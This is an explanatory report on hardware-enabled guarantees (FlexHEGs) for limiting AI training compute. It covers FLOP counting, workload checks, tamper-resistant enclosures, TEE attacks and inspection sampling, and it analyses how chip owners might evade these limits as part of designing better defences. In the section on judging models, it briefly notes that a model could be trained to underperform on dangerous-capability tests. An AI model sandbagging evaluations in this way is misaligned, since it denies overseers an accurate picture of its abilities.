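*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers could build a second processor to enforce changeable rules. Petrie and Aarne prefer a dedicated guarantee processor partly because outsiders could audit it. An accelerator is complicated and full of trade secrets, but the maker of a small, simple processor could publish the whole design.

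### What the guarantee processor can measure

The guarantee processor could draw on five kinds of data:

| Source | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator's memory | The model's weights and intermediate results | An attacker may be able to fake readings that pass through other components |
| Instructions sent to the accelerator | Which operations it should perform | The accelerator may not follow them |
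| Network traffic | How accelerators combine their work | It doesn't show what happens inside each one |
| Performance counters | Operations performed, memory use and link use | The accelerator supplies the figures itself |
| Power use | How hard the accelerator is working | It gives only a rough idea of the type of work |

Network traffic is particularly important for rules about training, because an accelerator's own activity may look the same in a small run as in a very large one.

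Comparing several measurements makes cheating harder, because an owner who wanted to make a busy chip look idle would have to falsify its power readings as well as its counters.

### The interlock

An interlock is a component on the accelerator's main data path. In the full version of the design, data and instructions can reach the accelerator only through the interlock, so the guarantee processor can monitor the traffic without trusting the accelerator or knowing how it works inside.

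The interlock can also stop work by withholding data or instructions. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) adds that the guarantee processor could cut the accelerator's power. Neither method damages the chip, so the owner can use it again for permitted work.

An interlock close to the accelerator's core has access to more data but has to handle much more traffic. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt each of its connections:

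| Connection | Traffic | Computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

These estimates are rough, and dedicated encryption circuits might do better. The estimates help explain why, for a first version, Petrie and Aarne favor the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses its own network cards, called Nitro, as a security boundary between customers.

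A network card would be a much less complete interlock. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators exchange data over NVLink without using the network cards, and their instructions come from processors in the same rack. The cards could monitor traffic between racks, but they would have to read the accelerators' memory to monitor activity within a rack. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker may be able to fake these readings.

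### Forming an encrypted cluster

Accelerators with guarantee processors would encrypt the data they send each other, so that only approved partners could read it. They would set up a cluster as follows:

1. The developer declares which accelerators will send data to which.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own accelerator's recipients in the declaration.
3. It looks up the recipients' public keys in a stored table or requests them from an outside authority, which can approve or refuse the connections.
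4. It generates a random session key and sends each recipient a copy, encrypted with that recipient's public key.
5. The recipients decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

The guarantee processors would cap cluster size by rejecting a declaration that listed too many accelerators. This works like a fixed set, except that the owner can choose the members and an update can change the maximum.

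The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues also proposes limiting traffic leaving the cluster, but as an average over several days, so the owner could load data quickly at the start of a job. An average also suits DiLoCo, the training method that synchronizes rarely. In the earlier example, exchanging 400 GB about every two hours averages 0.05 GB/s, far below the 1 GB/s limit proposed for fixed sets.

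Each accelerator uses one session key for all its recipients because training often involves sending the same data to many chips. An attacker who compromised one recipient could therefore read everything its senders transmitted with those keys and forge messages from them. Petrie and Aarne suggest making forgery harder by having each sender occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its private key. Some network switches add up data as it passes through, so they would need their own guarantee processors.

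### Counting FLOP across a cluster

With the cluster in place, the guarantee processors can enforce a limit on total training compute. They attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result that records how much computation went into it. If combining several results would push the total past the limit, the guarantee processors block the operation.

Adding up the receipts is hard because accelerators send data back and forth, so the same work can be counted twice. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its own result back. If each passed on only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add this to its own 2,000, making 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

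Petrie and Aarne avoid this double counting by keeping a separate count for each accelerator:

1. Each accelerator shuts down for long enough to clear its memory, then restarts.
2. Its interlock creates a new session ID and sets the count for that ID to zero.
3. The interlock raises the count as the accelerator works.
4. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every contributing accelerator and its count.
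5. The receiving interlock adds any new accelerators to its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.

In the example, A's log would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total.

Each entry takes about 30 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators would be about 30 MB. For the 2,048 chips that trained DeepSeek-V3, it would be about 60 kB. Petrie and Aarne consider even the larger log insignificant compared with the gigabytes of data that accelerators typically exchange.

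An interlock sends its log before the data, so during a long transfer the accelerator might keep computing and add new results to the data that follows. The log therefore includes an allowance for this extra work, and the interlock stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds it.

The method counts all the work that could have influenced a result. If an accelerator answered customers' questions for a month and then joined a training run, that month's work would count toward the run. The owner could avoid this by restarting the accelerator first. The method may also miss some work, such as failed attempts at a reasoning task that one accelerator never sends to another.

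### Cheating the count

A developer could claim to be using 80% of a data center to run models and 20% to train them, while using all of it for one training run. The FLOP log would reveal this because once accelerators in the supposedly separate parts exchanged results, their counts would appear in the same log, however the developer labeled the work.

False local counts are harder to prevent. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock can count accurately, using performance counters, the accelerator's instructions, its power use or some other method. If the counts come only from the accelerator's own counters, the limit still depends on trusting the accelerator.

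An attacker might be able to disguise the size of a run by compromising one interlock, without falsifying every count. That interlock could receive results from half a cluster and pass them to the other half with a log that showed almost no work. If all traffic between the halves went through it, the guarantee processors would register two smaller runs, a weakness that fixed sets share.

A developer could try to evade the compute limit without breaking any hardware by training up to the limit, saving the weights, and loading them into a restarted cluster as if they were ordinary data. Blocking all saved weights isn't practical, because large runs often restart for innocent reasons. Meta's training of Llama 3, for example, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Saved weights can therefore carry a signed certificate with their FLOP log so that an honest developer can resume the count, but a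 developer trying to evade the limit would remove the certificate.

Petrie and Aarne suggest two ways to deal with data that has no certificate. An auditor could inspect it and sign its hash (the fingerprint of the file), or the guarantee processor could require evidence that the data is several months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a three-month wait, reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months plus the training time. Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months. The cluster could train other models during the waits, so the rule would delay the developer without wasting computing power.

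A developer could also split a run between clusters working at the same time and disguise their exchanges as outside data. Petrie and Aarne think that delaying all outside data by a few seconds could be enough to slow such a run. That is plausible for ordinary training, which synchronizes at every step, but the delay would hardly affect clusters that use DiLoCo and synchronize every two hours.

The amount of data would be a better clue. In the earlier example, each group reads about 500 million tokens, or 2 GB of text, between synchronizations, but receives at least 200 GB of corrections. A developer who passed off the corrections as training text would have to explain a hundred times as much data as the training needed. Petrie and Aarne propose logging the amount of unexplained data, which could expose the deception unless the developer had a convincing excuse, such as training on video.

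Some splitting would leave no such trace. In their 2025 overview of the FlexHEG, Petrie and colleagues describe a system of several neural networks, each trained separately to handle certain kinds of input. The networks exchange so little data that a guarantee processor couldn't easily tell that they belonged together. It would be easier to tell with DeepSeek-V3, because its experts constantly exchange data during training. Petrie and colleagues expect the separate networks to perform worse than one large model, and suggest that a regulator look for groups of similar training runs.

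The count also ends when weights leave the protected chips unencrypted, since the owner can then continue training them on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues think this is somewhat unlikely to improve a model more than a tenfold increase in compute would. They recommend conservative limits on which models can leave. A tenfold gap is still large for a treaty, as it would turn a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP into something closer to 10²⁶.

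### Four ways to check a workload

Many rules concern the kind of work a cluster is doing, not just the amount. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to check this.

| Method | How it works | When it can stop a violation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and audit | The developer later gives an auditor records that match hashes stored in the hardware | Only after an audit | It is slow and reveals trade secrets |
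| Local scanning | Software on the device classifies the job from its code, power use and traffic | During the job | It can make mistakes, and owners can disguise jobs |
| Declared compute graph | The developer declares every operation, and the guarantee processor checks the declarations | Before or during the job | It needs substantial research and can produce huge logs |
| Approved framework | Developers can use the hardware only through software that leaves out forbidden functions or checks for them | Before the forbidden work runs | Developers have to adapt their programs |

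Logging is the simplest method. The hardware takes snapshots of its memory at random times and stores their hashes. In an audit, the developer has to provide snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that were used to get from one to the next. To protect secrets, regulators could wait several months before seeing the logs, or open them only after an incident, like an airplane's black box. Neither would stop a forbidden run in progress.

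Local scanning can act immediately and doesn't require developers to change their programs, but it relies on patterns. A developer whose lawful job looks suspicious may have to choose between stopping it and revealing what it does. An owner who doesn't mind getting caught can keep altering a forbidden job until the scanner accepts it.

An owner who wants to avoid detection faces more risk, because a better scanner might later find the violation in old logs. Petrie and Aarne also note that keeping the scanner's method secret would make the scanner harder to fool. But the method would be hard to keep secret from a state, and secrecy conflicts with the goal of letting every party inspect the system.

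A compute graph lists each operation and the data it uses. If the developer declares the whole graph in advance, the guarantee processor can reject a forbidden job before it starts. This would not work for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which chooses experts for each token as it runs. For such models, the developer would need to update the declaration during the job. The guarantee processor would check it periodically, so some forbidden work could take place between checks.

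Running declarations also produce an estimated 10 kB of data per second for each accelerator, according to Petrie and Aarne. A cluster of 100,000 would generate 1 GB per second, or about 86 TB a day, which is too much for every guarantee processor to store. The processors would have to divide the work and pass on summaries.

The guarantee processor could check the declarations by recomputing a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match the speed of one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could recheck about 0.5% of the work. If it chose whole operations at random, it would have about a 41% chance of catching at least one of 100 false declarations, and a 99% chance of catching at least one of 1,000. An accelerator may perform ten operations a second, so cheating throughout a long run would be very risky. These odds assume that the guarantee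 processor reads the real results and that the owner can't predict which ones it will check.

Recomputing results can't reveal work that the developer never declared. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues therefore proposes compute accounting, which adds up declared work and idle time and compares the total with what the hardware could have done. A large gap would suggest a hidden job.

An approved framework avoids much of this checking. It could require developers to state a model's size before training, or leave out certain operations. This is the most direct way to block forbidden work, but the framework has to be secure. Adapting PyTorch, which many developers already use, would be easier than starting from scratch, but its designers did not intend it to resist attacks by its own users.

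### Measuring a rule and judging a model

All four methods work best when the rule concerns something measurable, such as operations, data volume, bandwidth or the members of a cluster. Recognizing a type of training is harder. Petrie and Aarne hope guarantee processors could eventually detect reinforcement learning, but say researchers would first have to develop and test reliable classifiers.

A guarantee processor can't tell directly whether a model is dangerous, but it could require a standard safety test at regular intervals and block further training if the model failed. This rule is measurable because the processor can confirm that the test took place and record the score. However, a developer could train a dangerous model to underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues call designing tests that resist this a very difficult open problem.

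Some rules depend on facts outside the chip. A model that finds weaknesses in a computer system does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair the system or break into it. The guarantee processor could require a license for this kind of work, but a person or institution would have to judge the user's intentions before signing the license.

FlexHEGs are therefore more convincing for capping training compute than for identifying dangerous models. A compute cap may forbid some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones, but the chip can enforce it without anyone making a judgment during the run.

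### Changing the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, so changing them means installing an update. The processor accepts an update only if enough authorized parties have signed it. It ignores unknown signers and counts each authorized party once. A small change, such as a new number for an existing limit, could require fewer signatures than a complete replacement.

An owner could keep the old rules by never installing the update. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would make the accelerator depend on expiring usage licenses that state the oldest permitted version of the rules. An owner who didn't update would eventually be unable to use the chip.

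The license period determines how quickly a new rule takes effect. The FlexHEG papers give three months as an example. In that time, a cluster of 10,000 H100s still running under the old rules could exceed the training cap in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues.

A chip with expired rules could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, such as a small maximum cluster size, instead of stopping. This would protect owners from a regulator who withheld licenses, but the regulator couldn't force owners to fix flaws in the basic rules, so a loophole could last as long as the chips.

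### Keeping the owner's work confidential

The interlock would have access to valuable secrets, including model weights, so the 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues requires that nothing leave the device without the owner's permission and review. Owners could also compile updates themselves from published source code to check what they were installing.

When an owner does have to report something, the guarantee processor can limit the report to what is required. It could combine detailed receipts from thousands of accelerators into a signed statement that a model's training used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer trained the model.

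The owner of an air-gapped data center could bring in licenses and updates through a data diode, which physically allows data to travel in only one direction. Since no data could leave through the diode, the owner wouldn't have to trust the guarantee processor not to leak secrets.

Some other proposed features would reveal more. An outside authority that approves each cluster would learn how the developer arranges the chips. A later update could also make reporting a condition of using the hardware, which would make the owner's permission meaningless.

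Dalrymple's original plan included permanent restrictions to prevent such updates. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions probably couldn't include them. Designers would have to define terms like "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognize one, then put the definition in firmware that nobody could correct. Petrie and colleagues think the best way to protect owners may be to use FlexHEGs only for verification, or for commitments that owners choose to make, without forced updates. That would make the mechanism much less useful as a self-enforcing limit, because an owner could refuse a stricter rule.

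### Prototypes and funding

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 FlexHEG papers. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues mentioned an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. Such a device could help check an owner's claims, but power measurements alone can't show which accelerators contributed to a model.

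Related software is further along. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on using the trusted execution environments in existing processors to produce signed records of how developers train models. These records can provide evidence about a training run, but they don't stop a processor's owner from running different software that keeps no records.

None of these papers presents a complete working FlexHEG. Two later accounts from April 2026 still describe it as a proposal. They are *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which argues for protections in hardware over restrictions on access to models. Petrie and Aarne present their method of counting FLOP as a sketch and report no test of it.

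*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted work. By that estimate, even a project that began when the paper came out in July 2025 would not finish before about January 2027.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working version would cost $10 million to $100 million to develop. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining them into one system. The largest item may be the guarantee processor, at 10 to 40 person-years. They consider automatic checking of running compute graphs the most important breakthrough to aim for and the one that most needs further research.

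## Protecting the mechanism from tampering

All the mechanisms described so far work only if the owner cannot remove them. An owner who disconnects a FlexHEG's guarantee processor can ignore its rules, and one who extracts a chip's private key can answer attestations from another computer. The owner also keeps the chip in a private building for years, an advantage few attackers of ordinary computers have.

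### Resistance, response and evidence

Tamper resistance makes an attack slower and more expensive. Tamper response makes the device react to an attack, usually by erasing its keys or disabling itself. Tamper evidence leaves marks that the attacker can't remove. The same part can do more than one of these jobs. For example, Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for the company's cryptographic key storage devices, counts the epoxy around one model's electronics as both resistance and evidence.

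Tamper resistance works without an observer, but only until a patient attacker gets through. Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects it in time. If the owner of 10,000 H100s breaks every seal the day after an inspection and the next inspector comes 90 days later, the chips can have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by then, three times the training cap in the plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues. If the owner has smuggled the chips abroad, no inspector will ever see the seals.

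Petrie and Aarne match the type of protection to the type of adversary. Evidence of tampering deters covert adversaries, who need to keep their cheating secret, but not overt ones, such as a state that has decided to leave a treaty and doesn't mind who finds out. They therefore think evidence is enough to verify past use, but that a guarantee about future use needs a response to tampering that permanently disables the accelerator.

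Tamper evidence is probably quicker to build than tamper response, because it needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing seals and round-the-clock cameras from the monitoring of nuclear materials. Attackers could apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but defeating thousands of them undetected in a monitored data center would be much harder.

### Inside a secure enclosure

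The outermost layer of a secure enclosure is a physical barrier, which could surround one chip, a circuit board, a server tray or a whole rack. A barrier around a single chip leaves an attacker less surface to work on, and a manufacturer can add it early in the supply chain. But the wires outside it are exposed, so the chip has to encrypt what it sends. Designers can develop a larger barrier faster because it doesn't have to fit a particular chip, but a single breach exposes everything inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest using both, so that the outer barrier would make it hard for an attacker to get tools to the inner one.

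Sensors can detect a breach by measuring the electrical resistance of a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls, which changes if someone cuts the mesh. O'Gara and colleagues describe another method, in which a transmitter fills the enclosure with radio waves and a receiver measures how they reflect. An opening would probably change the pattern. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers had tested the prototype of this radio-wave method only with metal probes, so its response to other materials is less certain. Other sensors can monitor temperature, radiation, laser light and abnormal voltages. If each sensor can trigger the tamper response independently, an attacker can't prevent the response by defeating just one.

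The right response to tampering depends on what the enclosure protects. Erasing keys and data protects secrets such as model weights. A chip without its keys also can't produce valid attestations or decrypt messages from other protected chips, but it may still be able to compute.

With usage licenses, key erasure could achieve nothing at all. In the main version of Petrie's 2025 design, the chip holds only the key holder's public key, so there is no secret to erase. If an attacker bypasses the license check, the only useful response is to stop the chip from working. Petrie and Aarne compare three ways to do this:

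| Method | Effect on the chip | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitors that store electric charge | Excess voltage damages critical parts | They need a store of charge when the attack comes |
| Antifuses, tiny connections that can close but not reopen | Thousands or millions of them change permanently, and the chip no longer works | Engineers have to design them into the chip |
| Nanothermite, a material that releases intense heat | The heat destroys critical parts | It is experimental |

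Capacitors are the easiest to add to existing products. Explosives are a more drastic option. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025), a talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference, reported that small charges had clearly destroyed an older Nvidia data-center GPU in about half of eight trials. It listed permits, shipping rules, staff training and containment as unresolved. Those requirements make explosives a poor choice for buildings where technicians replace parts every day.

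The last layer is backup power. Without a battery, an owner could unplug the chip and open it while the sensors were off. But every battery eventually runs down, and if the chip does nothing when that happens, the owner can wait and then open it. The designer can prevent this by making the chip disable itself, but then a lawful buyer who leaves it in a warehouse for too long loses it. A designer who wants the limit to hold without an observer has to accept that risk, just as a chip with a usage license has to stop when no new license arrives.

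A physically unclonable function, or PUF, does not need a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny physical differences between devices, which in an enclosure could be the electrical properties of the mesh in the walls. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the chip can no longer reproduce its key, even if it had no power during the attack.

However, a PUF may take seconds to produce its key, while active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. A PUF also disables the chip only if the key unlocks something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained one unlocked copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it on every chip.

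### Cooling, repair and false triggers

Banks and governments have kept small cryptographic devices in protected enclosures for decades. AI accelerators are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat. An Nvidia B200 can produce 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and all of that heat has to pass through or around the enclosure.

If the barrier lies between the chip and its cooler, it has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds both, it has to let the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path into the enclosure. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside could pass its heat to a second loop outside without any liquid crossing the barrier. Data cables also have to pass through the enclosure, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists both cooling and fast connections between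 chips as obstacles.

Ideally, nobody would open an enclosure after the manufacturer closed it, but the more chips it holds, the more likely it is that one will need repair. If 5% of chips fail each year, the rate used earlier for fixed sets, an enclosure with eight chips has about a 34% chance of at least one failure in a year (1 − 0.95⁸). For a rack of 72, the chance is about 98%. The operator then has to leave the failed chips in place or call someone authorized to open and reseal the enclosure.

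Spare chips inside the enclosure would postpone repairs. Using spares is fairly easy in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, where all the chips connect through central switches, but in the grid that Google uses for its own AI chips, one failed chip also disrupts the routes between others.

False triggers matter more as the response becomes more destructive. If 100,000 chips have separate enclosures and each triggers falsely once in a thousand years on average, about 100 will trigger each year. If the response destroys the chips, the loss is about $3.1 million a year at the H100 price used earlier. That is only 0.1% of what the chips cost, but if one enclosure held 72 chips, a single false trigger would destroy $2.2 million worth of them. If each sensor can trigger the response independently, ten sensors with the same error rate would cause roughly ten times as many false triggers as one.

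A designer could reduce the damage by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. The chip could pause and request an inspection if it detects an unusual temperature, and disable itself if the mesh is cut. Pausing for an inspection again depends on an observer, and an attacker might look for methods that never trigger the shutdown.

### Enclosures for accelerators

Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from senior leaders. For one H100, that is about $300 to $600, $1,600, and $6,200, respectively. These amounts have to cover the whole FlexHEG, not just the enclosure.

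At least one company, TamperSec, is working on tamper-proof enclosures for AI accelerators. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the company's website as Happel (2026). On the forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that TamperSec's product prevents changes to AI chips at the scale of nanometers and stops attackers from disabling governance mechanisms. The same post advertised for an engineer to design and prototype the parts that detect tampering, so the claim is better evidence of what the company hopes to sell than of how the product would perform in an independent test.

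AI companies have their own reason to want tamper protection, because it would also make their models harder to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of security requirements meant to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It calls for tamper protection around an accelerator's processing cores and memory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so buyers have to approach chipmakers before a chip's architecture is settled.

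This demand could pay for much of the engineering, but a company protecting its own models wants an enclosure that keeps outsiders away from its data, and would be satisfied if the chip erased its keys when someone tampered with it. A regulator limiting that company's computing needs an enclosure that the company itself can't open, and a chip that stops working if the company tries.

### How similar protections have held up

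Certified security modules, which banks and others use to store cryptographic keys, have the best record of resisting tampering. The US government standard FIPS 140 rates them on four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. The manufacturers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the devices are strong or have just received less scrutiny.

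One of these products, Private Machines' ENFORCER SRX1, is about the size an accelerator would need. A HashiCorp page describes it as the first server certified at Level 4 and claims that it protects data even from someone with physical access. This is a vendor's description, but the certification suggests that tamper response can work for a whole server. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though they find it hard to estimate what an attack would cost per device. That figure matters most to a designer, because an attack that costs $100,000 a chip would make smuggling unprofitable but might not stop an intelligence service that needed only one key.

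Trusted execution environments have a much worse record against attackers with physical access. Academic researchers published three physical attacks on them in the fall of 2025. WireTap and Battering RAM compromised these environments using equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). TEE.fail extracted keys from the newest Intel and AMD versions using equipment that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel*.

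SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD both considered the attacks published before TEE.fail outside the scope of what their products protect against. Intel also pointed to an additional memory encryption feature on some processors and urged customers to protect their machines physically. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope, and AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures.

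Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. This is debatable for a cloud company that keeps its servers in a guarded building, but it is clearly right for a hardware limit on AI chips, where the likely attacker is the chips' owner.

The TEE.fail attack also broke attestation on Nvidia's AI GPUs, because their protected mode relies on a trusted environment in the server's main processor, which Intel or AMD makes. Thiergart and colleagues list the same dependence as a gap in Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A regulator who trusts an Nvidia attestation may therefore be relying on another company's chip, and that company excludes physical attacks from its threat model.

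Newer hardware closes some security gaps. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. However, the trusted execution environments that researchers broke in 2025 already encrypted their memory, and encryption doesn't detect whether someone has opened the machine.

These attacks are weaker evidence against secure enclosures, because the researchers worked on servers that anyone could open. To attack an enclosure, someone would first have to get through its barrier and past its sensors. The Hacker News (2025) also found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. A company may still fix a flaw that it considers "out of scope". In December 2025 AMD released fixes for a different flaw that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also placed that flaw outside the company's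 threat model.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In February 2021, Nvidia tried to make its new RTX 3060 graphics card less attractive to cryptocurrency miners, who were buying cards the company wanted to sell to gamers. The card halved its own speed when it detected Ethereum mining. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, describes the limiter as essentially a software lock.

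The mining limit lasted about a month before Nvidia published a driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) that removed it in some configurations. Miners could download the driver for free and needed no special access to the hardware. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* reported that Nvidia withdrew the driver, explaining that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development". By then, anyone could share copies.

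Nvidia put a similar limiter on later cards. Miners first found a way to reach about 70% of a card's full mining speed. After about a year, a mining company released software that reached 100% on at least one model, though PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported mixed results on others.

A usage license doesn't have to recognize what the chip is computing, so it would avoid one of the limiter's weaknesses, but the mistake that undid the RTX 3060's limiter could still defeat it. Engineers developing a licensed chip would probably also use internal firmware that skips the license check. If a copy with a valid signature leaked, secure boot would accept it. The ratchet that blocks old firmware would stop the leaked copy only if its version number were below the chip's minimum. The manufacturer therefore has to make sure that internal firmware runs only on a few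 test chips.

### One chip or all of them

A violator who wants a large cluster has to unlock thousands of chips, so it matters a great deal whether one successful attack works on all of them. If opening an enclosure takes two technicians a week and ruins one chip in five, unlocking 10,000 working chips would take 12,500 attempts and 25,000 technician-weeks, or about 480 years of work for one person. With a leaked firmware file, the violator would be able to unlock the same number in an afternoon.

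| What the attacker obtains | What it could unlock |
|---|---|
| One opened enclosure | The chips inside it |
| One chip's attestation key | Any number of computers posing as that chip, until a verifier notices duplicates |
| A software flaw or leaked firmware | Every chip that accepts it |

The middle row of the table shows that a physical attack on one chip can have effects beyond that chip. A verifier can limit the damage by checking that no chip's identity appears in two places at once, which requires a registry and someone to investigate duplicates. The varied security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design would make the scenario in the bottom row less likely.

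Software attacks on trusted environments are still appearing. Tom's Hardware reported on a 2026 attack called Fabricked, which let researchers read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations, with a 100% success rate and no physical access. The attacker has to control the server that hosts the protected program, which would be hard for an outsider but not for the chip's owner. An enclosure wouldn't stop an attack like this, because the attacker doesn't need to open it.

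AI systems that find software flaws make this problem worse for limits that rely on firmware. Searching a large program for a flaw used to require scarce experts, but a violator can now use a model for some of that work. Owners of large AI clusters would also have plenty of computing power for the search, including the chips they wanted to unlock. They could keep searching for as long as the chips were useful, and a single flaw could let them unlock every chip.

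The manufacturer can use the same tools before release, and it also has the source code. This helps most with small programs. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on some of its GPUs' control processors, which means proving mathematically that the code has certain properties. This is realistic for a simple program like a license check, but not for all the software that runs an accelerator. The mechanism needs a secure enclosure as well as secure firmware, because a proof doesn't protect against someone who physically disturbs the chip while the code is running.

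Better tools for finding flaws may eventually favor the manufacturer, if they catch most flaws before a chip ships. Until then, chips already in use would be the most exposed. Their firmware would contain flaws that nobody had used the new tools to look for, and their owners could decline the fixes unless expiring licenses required them to update.

### How many chips to inspect

When a limit relies on tamper evidence, inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If they choose chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

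chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a share p of the chips has been altered and inspectors check k chips at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues use the same formula for checking a data center's records. If 1% of the chips are altered, inspectors who check 300 have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The total number of chips hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000.

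The number of checks needed depends on the training cap, because the cap determines how many altered chips a violator needs. The table assumes that the owner of a data center with 100,000 H100s alters just enough of them to reach the cap in a year at 40% utilization.

| Training cap | Altered chips needed | Share of the data center | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 0.079% | 3,800 |
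| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 0.79% | 380 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 7.9% | 37 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 79,000 | 79% | 2 |

If each check took 15 minutes, 380 checks would take 95 hours, which a small team could manage. The 3,800 checks for the lowest cap would take 950 hours. Low caps are therefore harder to protect by inspection, and they are also harder to protect by limiting how many chips escape.

Sampling is much less effective when a violator needs only one altered chip. A single compromised interlock might disguise a large training run, and a few altered chips might link separate fixed sets. Checking 300 of 100,000 chips would have only a 0.3% chance of finding a single altered one, and inspectors would have to check 95,000 for a 95% chance. For these designs, tamper response matters more than sampling, unless inspectors can identify the few chips that carry traffic between sets and check all of them.

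The formula also holds only if inspectors recognize every altered chip they check. If they recognize only half, the effective share in the example falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detection from 300 checks drops to 78%. Doubling the number of checks makes up for this if the misses are random. If the attacker can reseal an enclosure perfectly, the chance of detection is zero however many chips the inspectors examine.

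False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If it wrongly flags one untampered chip in 1,000, an honest owner who has 300 chips inspected has about a 26% chance of having at least one flagged. Inspectors would need a slower, more reliable second test for flagged chips before anyone stopped renewing licenses or accused a state of breaking a treaty.

The owner also must not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose, or have time to swap altered chips for sound ones. Smaller, more frequent inspections help. Checking 100 chips a month for three months gives the same 95% chance of finding an altered chip as checking 300 at once, provided the altered chips stay in place. The chance of finding one in the first month is 63%.

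## Checking the chip's design and manufacture

Inspections for tampering can't find a weakness that someone added before the chip left the factory. Engineers call a malicious change hidden in a circuit a hardware Trojan. For example, a few altered gates could make a chip accept any usage license that contains a secret number, even one with a false signature. Anyone who knew the number could run the chip indefinitely, and no firmware update could repair the gates.

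### From design to delivery

Most companies that design chips do not make them. They rely on offshore foundries, especially for the most advanced chips, according to *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency. Each company that handles a chip has a different opportunity to change it.

Designers write a description of what the chip should do. Software turns this into a list of logic gates and connections, and then into a layout, a file that gives the shape and position of every part. A dishonest employee or supplier of ready-made circuits could add a Trojan at any of these stages. Colleagues and outside reviewers might notice it, but only if they can see the whole design.

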